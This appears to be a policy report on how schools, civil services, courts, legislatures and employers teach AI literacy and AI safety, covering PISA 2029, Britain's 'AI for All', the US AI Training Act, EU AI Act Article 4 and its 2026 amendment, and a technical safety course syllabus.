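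Vague definitions of AI literacy can leave even an ambitious programme "hollowed" by the time it reaches the classroom. Leah Junck of the Global Center on AI Governance criticised such definitions in the South African study, published in 2026. As Adams and colleagues summarise it, a broad definition allows narrow or purely technical interpretations, and overworked teachers are unlikely to work out for themselves how to make the subject meaningful to their pupils.

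If a syllabus says that pupils should "use AI responsibly", a teacher with 45 pupils and no training can meet that requirement by telling them not to copy their homework from ChatGPT. The ministry will then record that the school teaches responsible AI, which will be technically true. A requirement that pupils check a chatbot's claim against two other sources would be much harder to meet with so little teaching.

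Because the study relies on expert interviews in one country, it can't show how often lessons turn out like this. Other evidence from South Africa is consistent with it. According to an opinion article on TechCentral, a South African technology site, teachers are experimenting on their own because the education department has given them no direction, so some pupils get structured lessons and others get none. There has been some progress on teacher training. *From AI literacy to action*, published by the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body, describes a workshop that one speaker called a first step towards a national framework for AI in teacher education.

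*Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a study of Ghana's AI strategy, similarly argues that the country needs clear steps for building teachers' AI skills instead of broad promises of training. Teachers have to judge an AI system's output, adapt it to their pupils, protect those pupils and decide when to overrule the software, and a single workshop is unlikely to prepare them for all four.

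Equipment matters less than whether teachers know what to teach. *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026), a proposed curriculum for African schools, notes that only about 35 per cent of schools in a 2024 Kenyan survey had working internet. It ranks teacher development as the strongest influence on whether a curriculum has any effect, and it is designed so that younger pupils can manage without devices. Several of the OECD and Commission's examples don't need a computer either. In one, a pupil plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and the class watches what happens when an item doesn't fit the rules. A good teacher can teach a lot about AI's failures this way.

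Governments find it easier to connect schools to the internet than to train teachers. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan's schools will launch AI education* says that 819 schools will get fibre-optic cable in 2025 and 1,191 in 2026. Kazakhstan is training teachers through a "cascade", in which the programme's staff train leading teachers, who get a certificate from MIT and then train their colleagues. This is probably the only affordable way to reach a whole country quickly, but it means most teachers learn from someone who has only just learned the subject. They will still be able to present a slide about how machine learning works fairly well. They probably won't gain the confidence to lead a discussion about a fake image of a classmate, so the lessons on risk are likely to suffer most.

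Companies are filling part of the gap in the United States. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a $23 million training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, at about $58 each. The union's involvement gives teachers more say over the content than they would have in a course run by a company alone, but the funders sell the products that the teachers will have to assess.

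### What PISA will test in 2029

Many governments will soon get their first independent check on some of this teaching from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. PISA covers reading, mathematics and science, plus one extra subject that changes each time. In 2029 the extra subject will be media and AI literacy. More than 90 countries and economies will take part that year, but some may skip the extra subject, as the United States did with creative thinking in 2022.

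The draft, which may change before the final version, sets out five competences for pupils: finding and using information, analysing and evaluating it, taking part and collaborating online, creating media, and acting ethically and responsibly. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want pupils to ask who made a message or an AI system, for whom and why, and how it represents or distorts reality. The dangers they mention include error-filled AI answers, manipulation, identity theft and online grooming.

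Pupils taking the PISA 2029 assessment will work in a simulated online world that includes social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. In the draft's example, a pupil gets instructions through a chat tool and opens a news page that needs checking. The pupil can then open a new tab, search, compare several websites and send back an answer.

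Testing teenagers with a web page is much better than asking whether they feel confident about spotting misinformation, because examiners can see whether they look anything up. However, pupils in a test know that something may be wrong with the page. At home, the same pupils might share it without checking if a friend had sent it.

PISA will also give ministries a reason to teach what it measures. That should help with checking sources and recognising persuasion, which the draft covers well. It will do less for subjects closer to AI safety, such as testing a system for dangerous behaviour or keeping control of it. The extra subject usually changes with each round, so countries may have no later test to show whether their pupils have improved since 2029.

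## How are officials, judges and legislators trained?

A benefits officer who trusts a chatbot too much can stop somebody's rent money, and the person who loses it may never have used AI. In the Global Index, 78 of the 135 countries had at least one initiative to train government staff. The courses that reach the most officials are short, general introductions, although officials do very different jobs.

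### Four jobs that need different courses

| Group | What they must be able to do | What a good course would have them practise |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who use AI tools | Catch a wrong answer, protect personal data and know when not to use the tool | Checking a chatbot's draft letter against the case file |
| Buyers | Write down what the system must do, test the seller's claims and put the results in a contract | Comparing two bids using trial results |
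| Regulators and judges | Work out how a system influenced a decision and whether that was lawful | Questioning an expert witness about a risk score |
| Ministers and legislators | Decide which uses to allow, who answers for harm and what powers a regulator needs | Hearing experts who disagree about a draft law |

An hour or two of training can cover the basics for an official who uses a chatbot to draft letters. Officials who buy AI systems need longer, and they also need a data scientist and a lawyer they can consult. Judges learn best from cases. Legislators have very little time and hear from many lobbyists, so who teaches them matters more than it does for the other groups.

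UNESCO published a competency framework for civil servants in 2022. It covers planning and designing digital services, using and governing data, and managing digital projects, along with attitudes such as curiosity and trust. AI is only one part of the framework, which came out shortly before ChatGPT, so a ministry that adopts it will still have to write its own lesson on what staff may paste into a chatbot.

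UNESCO also runs training itself. AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO trains Egyptian civil servants in responsible AI governance* describes sessions that covered the basics of AI, data protection, confidentiality and bias. Participants said afterwards they felt more confident about using AI securely.

### Britain's hour for every civil servant

Each year the British civil service picks one subject for all its staff to study, in a programme called One Big Thing. The 2025 subject was "AI for All", and the course ran from 13 October 2025 to 13 February 2026. It had four 15-minute online modules, followed by activities that each department designed for its own staff, according to the UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025). According to HMRC's *One Big Thing*, the first module explains what AI is, how government already uses it and why it matters to the learner's job.

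Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that more than 221,000 civil servants took part in the course. It was meant for all of Britain's roughly 550,000 civil servants, so about two in five took part. The UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing* (2025) reports 160,000 participants for the previous year, when the subject was innovation.

Officials who take part in a course may not finish it. *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*, published by National Technology News, reports that about 9,500 of the 72,258 staff at HMRC, the tax authority, had completed the course's 15-minute first part (13.2 per cent). The course may still have been open when HMRC counted, and about 35 per cent of its staff had received some kind of AI training.

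At the other end of the scale, the AI Accelerator turns existing civil servants into machine learning engineers. It had 49 graduates in its first year, according to *One year of the AI Accelerator* (2026). Officials who buy or supervise AI systems need more than an hour's introduction but don't need to become engineers.

A programme at Imperial College London comes closer to what they need, though it has only 20 places. The college's *From Theory to Practice* describes a session in which participants learned how developers improve the reasoning of language models, then heard from government evaluators how to tell whether an AI tool is having the intended effect.

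### A course shared by India, Rwanda and the Emirates

India's online learning platform for civil servants, iGOT Karmayogi, hosts a catalogue of 105 courses on AI and other emerging technologies, according to GConnect's report of a government answer in parliament. The choice of course matters as much here as in Singapore's catalogue for the public.

Apolitical, a company that runs an online learning network for public servants, offers a widely used course called "Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government". It covers the main benefits and risks of AI in the public sector. Apolitical (2026) reports that 100,000 Indian civil servants have taken it, a small share of a public workforce of millions.

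Rwanda made the same course compulsory for its entire public service. Nearly 200,000 people have completed it, at least 76 per cent of them frontline workers. The United Arab Emirates made the course compulsory for more than 54,000 federal staff, and 50.5 per cent of those enrolled had finished within two months, by June 2025, according to Apolitical's *How the UAE government made AI training mandatory*.

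Making a course compulsory clearly gets people to finish it, whereas most Europeans who enrolled in Finland's longer, voluntary Elements of AI didn't. But all these figures come from the company that provides the training, and they count completions, not what people learned. A course that works in Kigali, Delhi and Abu Dhabi also can't teach officials much about their own country's privacy law or how a citizen there can appeal, so each government has to add that part.

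Apolitical's AI training has support from Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation, so the concerns about company-funded courses for the public apply to it too. Its data suggest that a general introduction isn't enough. Apolitical's *Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) reports that only 37 per cent of officials who support AI projects said they had a plan for building their skills. These officials had chosen to take Apolitical's online assessment, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues.

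### America's law on training buyers

The United States has a law specifically on AI training for government procurement staff. President Biden signed the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act*, usually called the AI Training Act, on 17 October 2022. It covers federal agency staff who manage programmes, develop and test systems, award contracts, handle logistics or estimate costs, and agency heads can add others.

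The Act gives the job to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB had a year to set up a training programme, must provide it at least annually after that, and must update it at least every two years. The required topics are:

- how AI works
- how it can benefit the government
- its risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy
- ways to reduce those risks
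- future trends, including national security

This training counts as AI safety education because the Act requires it to cover risks and remedies. The Act requires OMB to offer the training but doesn't require any official to take it. OMB must measure participation and collect feedback, but it doesn't have to assess what participants learned. The Act expires after ten years, in October 2032.

Training began in 2023, and a larger series ran from 4 September to 29 October 2024. More than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered for its 21 sessions, according to *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) by the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's central purchasing. The series had separate tracks for buyers, leaders and technical staff, and the teachers came from universities including Stanford, Princeton and George Washington. Average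 satisfaction was 92 per cent.

In *What federal buyers need to succeed with AI-enabled procurement* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025), Timothy Cooke finds little evidence that a significant share of federal buyers get such training. He compares some 12,000 registrations by September 2024 with about 200,000 federal acquisition staff, which would be 6 per cent. Cooke's company sells an AI course for government buyers, so he benefits if readers agree with him.

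His comparison also slightly understates the Act's reach, because about 162,000 of those staff work for the Defense Department, which the Act doesn't cover. 12,000 would be a quarter of the roughly 48,000 staff in civilian agencies, but that overstates the share, because leaders and engineers also registered and some people who register for an online session don't attend. The true share is probably between the two figures.

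The exemption may be the bigger problem, because it leaves out more than three-quarters of the government's buyers, including those who buy AI for weapons. The Defense Department is now preparing its own compulsory AI training. An official in charge of it described some of the material as "very basic" (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*).

The Act's duties were still in force in July 2025, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed them. Public signs of the training have become harder to find. GSA's *Events and training* page, last updated on 16 October 2026, listed one upcoming event, a hackathon for building AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. That event won't teach contracts officers how to question vendors. Officials can still watch past sessions if they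 sign in, so the training may be continuing out of public view.

In June 2025 two members of the House, Nancy Mace and Shontel Brown, introduced the AI Training Extension Act to widen the law (US Congress' *H.R. 3775* (2025)). The bill would open the training to supervisors, managers and other staff whose work doesn't involve purchasing, as FedScoop (2025) reported. BillTrack50 records no action since the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced.

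### What a trained buyer asks

An official at a benefits office is considering a system that screens claims for fraud. The company selling it advertises it as 95 per cent accurate. An untrained official may well think that sounds excellent and move on to the price.

An official trained to buy AI systems asks how many of the people a fraud-detection system flags have done nothing wrong. Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and the system flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones, so about 73 per cent of the flagged claims would be honest.

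| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The system is right about 94,900 claims, so the advertisement is fair, although a system that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate. Of the 6,700 people the advertised system flags, 4,900, or 73 per cent, are honest. Fraud is rare, so even a small error rate among honest people produces more false alarms than real cases.

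The buyer then asks for results at other settings, because the company can usually adjust how suspicious a claim must look before the system flags it. A stricter setting might catch only 1,200 of the fraudulent claims but flag 980 honest ones instead of 4,900. The office, rather than the company, should decide how many innocent people it is willing to investigate to catch one more fraudster.

Averages can also hide who gets flagged. If most of the 4,900 are disabled people or migrants, the office may be breaking discrimination law. An internal British assessment made public in 2024 found that a system for selecting benefit claims to investigate produced uneven results by age, disability and nationality. The buyer should ask for error rates for each group, and for enough test cases in each group to make those rates meaningful.

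**Who tested it, and on what?** Companies often test on their own data. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), OMB's 2025 guidance tells agencies to use data that the seller can't see and that resemble real use as closely as possible. The benefits office could use its own past claims, but these show only the fraud that investigators happened to find. It would do better to have experienced staff thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims, then compare their findings with the system's.

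Officials have to keep testing a system after they buy it, because the company will update the software and claimants' circumstances will change. GAO reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to meet its deadlines when it bought AI to help communities plan for disasters. The agency then found that it couldn't require the company to do further testing. A trained buyer writes repeat tests into the contract, with a right to suspend the system if it fails one.

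If a proper check of a flagged claim takes half an hour, checking 6,700 claims a year takes 3,350 hours, or about two full-time staff. An office that allows only three minutes a claim won't get proper human review. The buyer should ask what reviewers see besides the score and whether they can overrule it without a manager's permission. The office could also add some claims it knows to be honest to the queue and see whether reviewers clear them.

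The buyer needs to know whether payments stop while the office investigates an objection, what reason the letter gives, and whether the person who hears the appeal can ignore the score. The company must agree to hand over the records an appeal would need, so that it can't refuse later on the grounds that its method is a trade secret. The office should also count successful appeals, since a sudden rise may be the earliest sign that something has gone wrong.

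These questions are harder to ask without technical help. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help assess benefit claims, and its officials told GAO they had struggled to set good criteria for choosing between bidders because they lacked technical expertise. Training should teach buyers to recognise when they need an expert.

Not buying a system is sometimes the right decision. The same department dropped one meant to find signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, after deciding that the system didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. But it kept no record of what it had learned, even though it was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

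### Judges and regulators

Judges meet AI as evidence, as the subject of a dispute and as a tool in their own offices. In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the company kept its method secret. The state's supreme court let judges keep using such scores, but ruled that a score couldn't determine the sentence and must come with a written warning about its limits. One warning is that the score describes groups of similar offenders, not the individual defendant. A judge who has never studied statistics may not see how much this limit matters.

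UNESCO opened a free online course for judges, "AI and the Rule of Law", in 2022. It covers the use of AI in justice systems, online courts, bias in algorithms, human rights and the ethics of AI, which suits judges much better than a lesson on prompts. But the course appeared before most courts had to deal with chatbots. In 2023, UNESCO followed it with a toolkit that judicial colleges can use to build their own courses.

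Few courts seem to have prepared their staff to use AI. In a UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court staff in 96 countries, 44 per cent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had given them guidelines or training. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including false quotations, after people working for them had used AI. Judges therefore need some of the same practical training as other staff, and they also have to check the work of their clerks and interns.

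Regulators need more technical skill than judges, because they have to find problems before anybody sues. They must know which documents to demand from a company, how to read its test results and when to run tests of their own. UNESCO has worked with a Dutch regulator and the European Commission since 2023 to prepare national authorities for supervising AI. Small regulators will probably have to share specialists, since one inspector can't be an expert on hospital software, hiring tools and chatbots.

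### Ministers and legislators

The AI Training Act covers only the executive branch, so it doesn't require training for members of Congress or their staff. Legislators everywhere rely on voluntary briefings, which are usually short.

Stanford University has held a boot camp on AI for congressional staff since 2022. Training these staff is sensible because they draft bills and prepare questions for hearings, but they change jobs often and take what they learned with them. Senators held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in autumn 2023, where they heard from company chiefs, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. Critics complained that the public couldn't watch and that technology executives were too prominent, particularly at the opening session.

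AI safety institutes contribute mainly through written material. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute coordinate the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its second edition, published in February 2026, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. The risks it covers include loss of control over AI, which most courses for the public leave out. The report makes no policy recommendations, so politicians from any party can use it.

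A long report cannot replace a conversation in which a minister can admit to not understanding something. It also goes out of date quickly, and shorter updates have appeared between editions. A parliament could ask its safety institute for a private briefing every few months, with an independent critic present because a government institute may be reluctant to embarrass ministers.

### Using a chatbot or judging a risk

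Critics object that most of this training teaches officials to use AI, not to judge whether it is safe. The British programme partly supports their objection. *All civil servants to get AI training* (Markson, 2025) reports that, when the Cabinet Office announced the programme, civil servants were to work out how AI could streamline their own work. The civil service justified the course by saying that only 28 per cent of its staff felt confident using AI at work. In America, GSA has promoted the free series *Mastering Agentic AI Systems* to federal employees.

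Some people who want more AI are also pressing for more training. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, urged ministers to train civil servants. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said staff wouldn't become "magically more productive" because the government had bought AI platforms, according to City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*. He wanted them trained to use AI "safely and effectively", a phrase that doesn't specify how much training time each aim should get.

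The British government replies that it does teach responsible use. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that "AI for All" gave staff the skills to use AI responsibly when drafting advice and letters. She added that an ethics framework and other guidance help teams manage risks, and that departments run large pilots to see how AI performs. Mian (2026), who heads Britain's science and technology department, told the committee in July that the government doesn't think any single measure is enough and expects results from the combination.

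That is a reasonable answer for someone who drafts letters. They mostly need to check the output and keep personal data out of the wrong tools, and an hour can cover both. The answer is much less convincing for buyers and for officials who supervise automated decisions. An ethics framework on a website helps only people who recognise that they have a problem it covers, and they need training to do that.

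The plans for 2026–27 do little to fill this gap. Mian's letter promises all civil servants free, company-led technology courses and certificates. Its main measure of success is the share of civil servants in digital, data and cyber jobs, which the government wants to raise from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent by 2030. Other measures include how many people start and finish courses. A department could do well on all of these and still buy a benefits system without asking how many honest people it would wrongly flag for fraud.

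Surveys of civil servants don't show whether AI training works either. Dunton's *People Survey 2025* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of respondents to the annual staff survey in autumn 2025 said AI saved them at least an hour a week. That figure doesn't show whether they used AI carefully, because not checking a chatbot's answers also saves time. PoliticsHome's *Nearly Half Of Civil Servants Doubt They Will Get Proper Training* (2025) reports a survey by the trade union Prospect in which 49 per cent weren't confident of getting the training they needed. That survey came before "AI for All" began, so it can't show whether the course helped. The British government could measure this with tests like those it gave some civil servants before and after its 2023 course on data, which Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* (2025) describes.

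The best recent evidence on practice is GAO's audit of 13 AI purchases at four American departments and agencies, including Defense. It was published in April 2026, three and a half years after the AI Training Act became law. Officials at all four said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. They had trouble writing requirements, testing products and understanding prices. None of the four systematically recorded the lessons from its purchases, but all accepted GAO's recommendation to start doing so.

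GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so they can't represent all federal purchases, and it didn't evaluate the training. Some of the contracts also predate the Act. Still, the buyers were among the government's more experienced with AI. Training based on their mistakes would probably help the next buyer more than another introduction to AI, but someone would first have to record those mistakes.

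## When does the law require people to be taught about AI?

The American AI Training Act requires the government to offer AI courses to its purchasing staff, but the staff don't have to take them. The European Union went further and required employers to train the people who work with AI. Laws in Japan and South Korea direct the state to educate the public. Whether the duty falls on employers or the state matters most when no teaching happens, because a regulator can ask an employer for its training records and sometimes punish it, but a citizen whose government offers no lessons can do little except complain or vote.

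### The European duty on employers

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest AI literacy duty on employers. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) describes the EU as the first jurisdiction to impose one across the whole economy.

The duty rests on the definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56), which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces. It defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to make "an informed deployment of AI systems" and to be aware of AI's benefits, dangers and possible harms. The definition covers providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. It also covers "affected persons", such as job applicants scored by an AI system. Because the definition includes awareness of harm, training that meets it counts as AI safety education.

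Article 4, which began to apply on 2 February 2025, is narrower than the definition. It required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on their behalf. They had to consider what those people already knew, where they would use the system and whom they would use it on. Public authorities count as deployers, so a benefits office has the same duty as a bank. The definition includes the job applicant, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to teach them, or to teach a pensioner who uses a chatbot at home.

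Cabral (2025) argues on the EU Law Analysis blog that, on one reading, the mismatch between the two articles means the definition doesn't fit Article 4 and the duty can't apply at all. Regulators have nevertheless treated the duty as applicable.

### What the Commission expected

"Sufficient" is a vague word, and employers wanted to know what it meant. In the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, officials declined to set a syllabus but listed what an employer should cover or consider as a minimum:

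- what AI is, how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and their opportunities and dangers
- whether the organisation develops AI or only uses it
- the risks of its particular systems, and whether staff need to know how to reduce them
- what staff already know, and which people the systems affect

A company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text has to tell them about risks such as hallucination, in which a chatbot invents facts. Asking staff to read the instructions may well not be enough. But the Commission didn't require a certificate, an AI officer or a test of what employees had learned, and an internal record of the training would be sufficient.

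This list is better than the syllabus of most public courses because it starts from the systems people use and what can go wrong with them. But without a test, an employer could satisfy it with a session nobody understood.

The European Commission also began collecting examples of what organisations already did in its *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025), which appeared two days after Article 4 began to apply. The first entries came from members of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for organisations preparing for the Act, and a second survey was open to anyone. The repository now holds more than 40 practices from companies and public bodies, according to the Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

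The repository is meant to help organisations learn from one another, and it is useful to a small firm that doesn't know where to start. The Commission checks entries only for transparency and reliability and doesn't endorse them. It also warns that copying an entry doesn't create a presumption that an employer has complied with the law.

### What changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, replaced Article 4 on 27 July 2026. The comparison below uses the adopted regulation, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

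| | Article 4 from February 2025 | Article 4 from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, to their best extent | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level each person must reach | Not specified | Employers need not guarantee any specific level |
| People covered | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same |
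| Commission and member states | No duty in this article | Support employers' efforts, especially those of small firms; the Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply |
| European AI Board, which represents the member states | No duty in this article | Adopt recommendations, including common objectives |

The definition of AI literacy stayed the same, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms.

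Employers still have a duty. The Commission's proposal of November 2025, summarised on Mondaq, would have moved it from organisations to the EU and national authorities. But Parliament's amendments of 26 March 2026 kept an explicit duty on providers and deployers, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), and the final law kept that approach.

The new duty requires governments to help employers train their staff, but Article 4 still doesn't require governments to teach the public.

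The new wording requires employers to make an effort rather than achieve a result. Suppose a firm shows its staff a one-hour video, and half of them continue to paste customers' details into a chatbot. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that the staff's AI literacy was plainly insufficient. Under the new wording, the firm can reply that it took a measure and didn't have to guarantee what anyone learned. The regulator could still object that a useless video doesn't support the development of literacy, but that case would be harder to win.

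The advice to employers has barely changed. In *AI literacy*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains the amended article and tells organisations to ensure a general understanding of AI, consider their own role, consider the risks of each system in its context and keep up with new developments. The first three come almost word for word from the Commission's earlier list. An employer that followed the 2025 guidance has no reason to redo its training.

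Staff who oversee the most consequential systems lose more from the Omnibus's delay to a separate, stricter rule. Article 26 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets public benefits. It requires organisations that use them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus kept this rule's wording but postponed its start, although Velasco and colleagues describe the rule as unchanged and in force. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities that already have a high-risk system by then may have until August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. Until the rule applies, only the weakened Article 4 covers the training of, for example, an official who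 reviews an AI system's fraud alerts.

### Who can enforce it

According to the Commission's guidance, national market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, were due to start enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days earlier. The stricter duty therefore applied for almost 18 months, during which no authority was due to enforce it.

Cabral pointed out that Article 99(3) to (5) of the Act, which sets EU-wide fines, doesn't list Article 4, and called it strange to create an obligation without a matching fine. Member states can set their own penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. An employer could therefore be fined in one country for neglect that would lead only to a warning in another. The Commission advised that a penalty would be more likely where poor training had led to an incident.

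The Omnibus seems to have created an EU-level fine for a small group of companies while softening the duty for everybody. It gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can fine these companies for breaking "any applicable provision" of the Act, including provisions without a fine of their own. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and for a large company the higher figure applies.

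Read literally, that includes Article 4. A company that makes both a chatbot and the model behind it could face a large fine for failing to train the staff who work on it. An accountancy firm that only uses the chatbot would instead answer to its national authority. But Article 75c doesn't mention literacy, and a company would surely contest such a fine in court.

Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the Act can also complain to the authority. Somebody who suffers harm can sue under national law, although the Act creates no right to compensation. A rejected job applicant who sued would probably have to show that the recruiter lacked training, that the rejection caused a loss and that better training would have changed the decision, which is very hard to prove.

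The main pressure to comply with Article 4 may end up coming from the courts. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if it causes harm, and recommends keeping records of who took which training. This gives employers a legal reason to comply even if no regulator inspects them.

### Was it right to soften the duty?

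Parliament and the member states gave their reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. The legislators also argued that AI literacy should be a "strategic priority" regardless of regulations and possible sanctions. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package also delayed the high-risk rules and banned apps that create fake nude images, so the vote doesn't show what members thought about training.

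The strongest opposition came before the final text, when the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), objected to the Commission's plan to take the duty away from employers. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) argued that any new duty on the Commission or governments should "complement, not replace" the responsibility of organisations that develop and use AI. The final text largely follows the structure they wanted, with duties on both employers and governments, but the employers' duty is weaker than the one they had asked to keep.

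In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic adjustment. The German learning platform offers AI courses, so it gains from any law that keeps employers looking for them.

The complaint about burdens is only partly convincing. The old duty required only best efforts from employers, and the Commission had ruled out compulsory tests and certificates. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its adverts could probably have complied with a short talk and a note in a file. But bakery owners don't read Commission guidance, and Velasco and colleagues describe a training market with no minimum standard, where sellers have every incentive to offer courses that merely look compliant. A clear statement in the law itself that nobody has to guarantee results may keep some small firms from buying such courses.

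The argument that literacy should be a priority regardless of the law is weaker. The old wording posed little risk to firms that already prioritised literacy, and the duty mattered most for those that didn't. Without a legal duty, employers tend to train people for productivity, which is a different aim from teaching them how a system fails.

Neither version specifies how much AI literacy a given job requires. Velasco and colleagues propose three levels: a baseline for everyone, training on particular systems for people who must use them, and a documented assessment, reviewed at least once a year, for those who oversee high-risk systems. The AI Board could include something like this in the recommendations it now has to write. This would be more useful than another collection of examples, because an employer could look up what a particular employee needs.

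### Laws that give the job to the state

Japan, South Korea and Italy have written public education about AI into law. None of the three laws sets aside money for it or penalises a government that fails to provide it.

| Law | What it asks of the state | Money for teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | Promote education, learning and publicity about AI | A general duty to take financial measures for AI policy, but no sum |
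| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Publicise and teach a plan for putting AI ethics principles into practice | A general duty to find stable funding for AI policy, but no sum |
| Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025 | Issue decrees that provide for AI literacy and training | Almost the whole law must add nothing to public spending |

Article 15 of Japan's AI law aims to give the public a wide understanding of AI and an interest in it. It doesn't mention risks, so the government could comply with a campaign that only promotes the technology. However, the law's general principles mention that AI can assist crime, leak personal information and infringe copyright, which gives officials a reason to cover these dangers. Unusually, Article 8 also asks citizens to try to deepen their own understanding, though the law contains no penalties.

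South Korea's law comes closer to requiring safety education. Article 27 allows the government to adopt ethics principles, which can cover preventing AI from harming people's lives, bodies and mental health. The science minister must then draw up a plan for everyone involved in developing or using AI to follow these principles, and must publish and teach the plan. Another article allows but doesn't require the government to support AI training for employees of small firms. The Act's fines, of up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), are for companies that fail to tell users about AI, don't appoint a required local representative or defy an official order, and don't cover failures to teach.

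A legal duty to teach people about AI may achieve little without funding. Italy's parliament, for example, told the government to write rules on AI literacy courses, including courses that professional bodies would run for their members, but ruled out new spending on almost everything in the law. Ministries can use their existing budgets, though they then have to cut something else to fund an AI course.

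Governments rarely write laws that fine themselves, and a fine would only move public money between accounts. A parliament can still make a duty to educate specific enough for an auditor to check, as with Beijing's minimum hours for AI lessons and the deadlines in the American AI Training Act. By contrast, Japan's duty to promote understanding is so general that it would be hard to show the government had broken it. A law on public education could require the government to offer every adult a free course on fraud, privacy and how to challenge an automated decision, and to report each year how many people finished it.

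## How are technical AI safety specialists trained, and what do governments contribute?

People who test advanced AI systems professionally have to write code, follow the mathematics behind the systems and notice when a test result is misleading. This takes much more training than European employers are legally required to give their staff, which can be as little as a short talk about chatbots. The best-known short courses for these specialists are run by donor-funded groups. Governments mostly contribute before and after the courses, by funding doctorates and research and by hiring some of the graduates.

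### One syllabus, unit by unit

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course for researchers, engineers and people early in their careers. It takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join a two-hour video call with an expert and about eight other people.

Applicants should know roughly how companies train language models, including gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score. BlueDot Impact offers a two-hour introduction for those who don't. Its *The technical challenge with AI* gives the times below, which exclude video calls.

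| Unit | What participants study | Listed time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The technical challenge with AI | Why making AI safe is hard | Not given |
| 2. Training safer models | Choosing training data, teaching right and wrong, other techniques | 3 h 25 min |
| 3. Detecting danger | Evaluations, and how one AI company tests its models | 2 h 40 min |
| 4. Understanding AI | What happens inside a model | 2 h 35 min |
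| 5. Minimising harm | Defences for when a model is unsafe or someone misuses it | 2 h 40 min |
| 6. Start contributing | Choosing a speciality and writing a one-page plan | 2 h 50 min |

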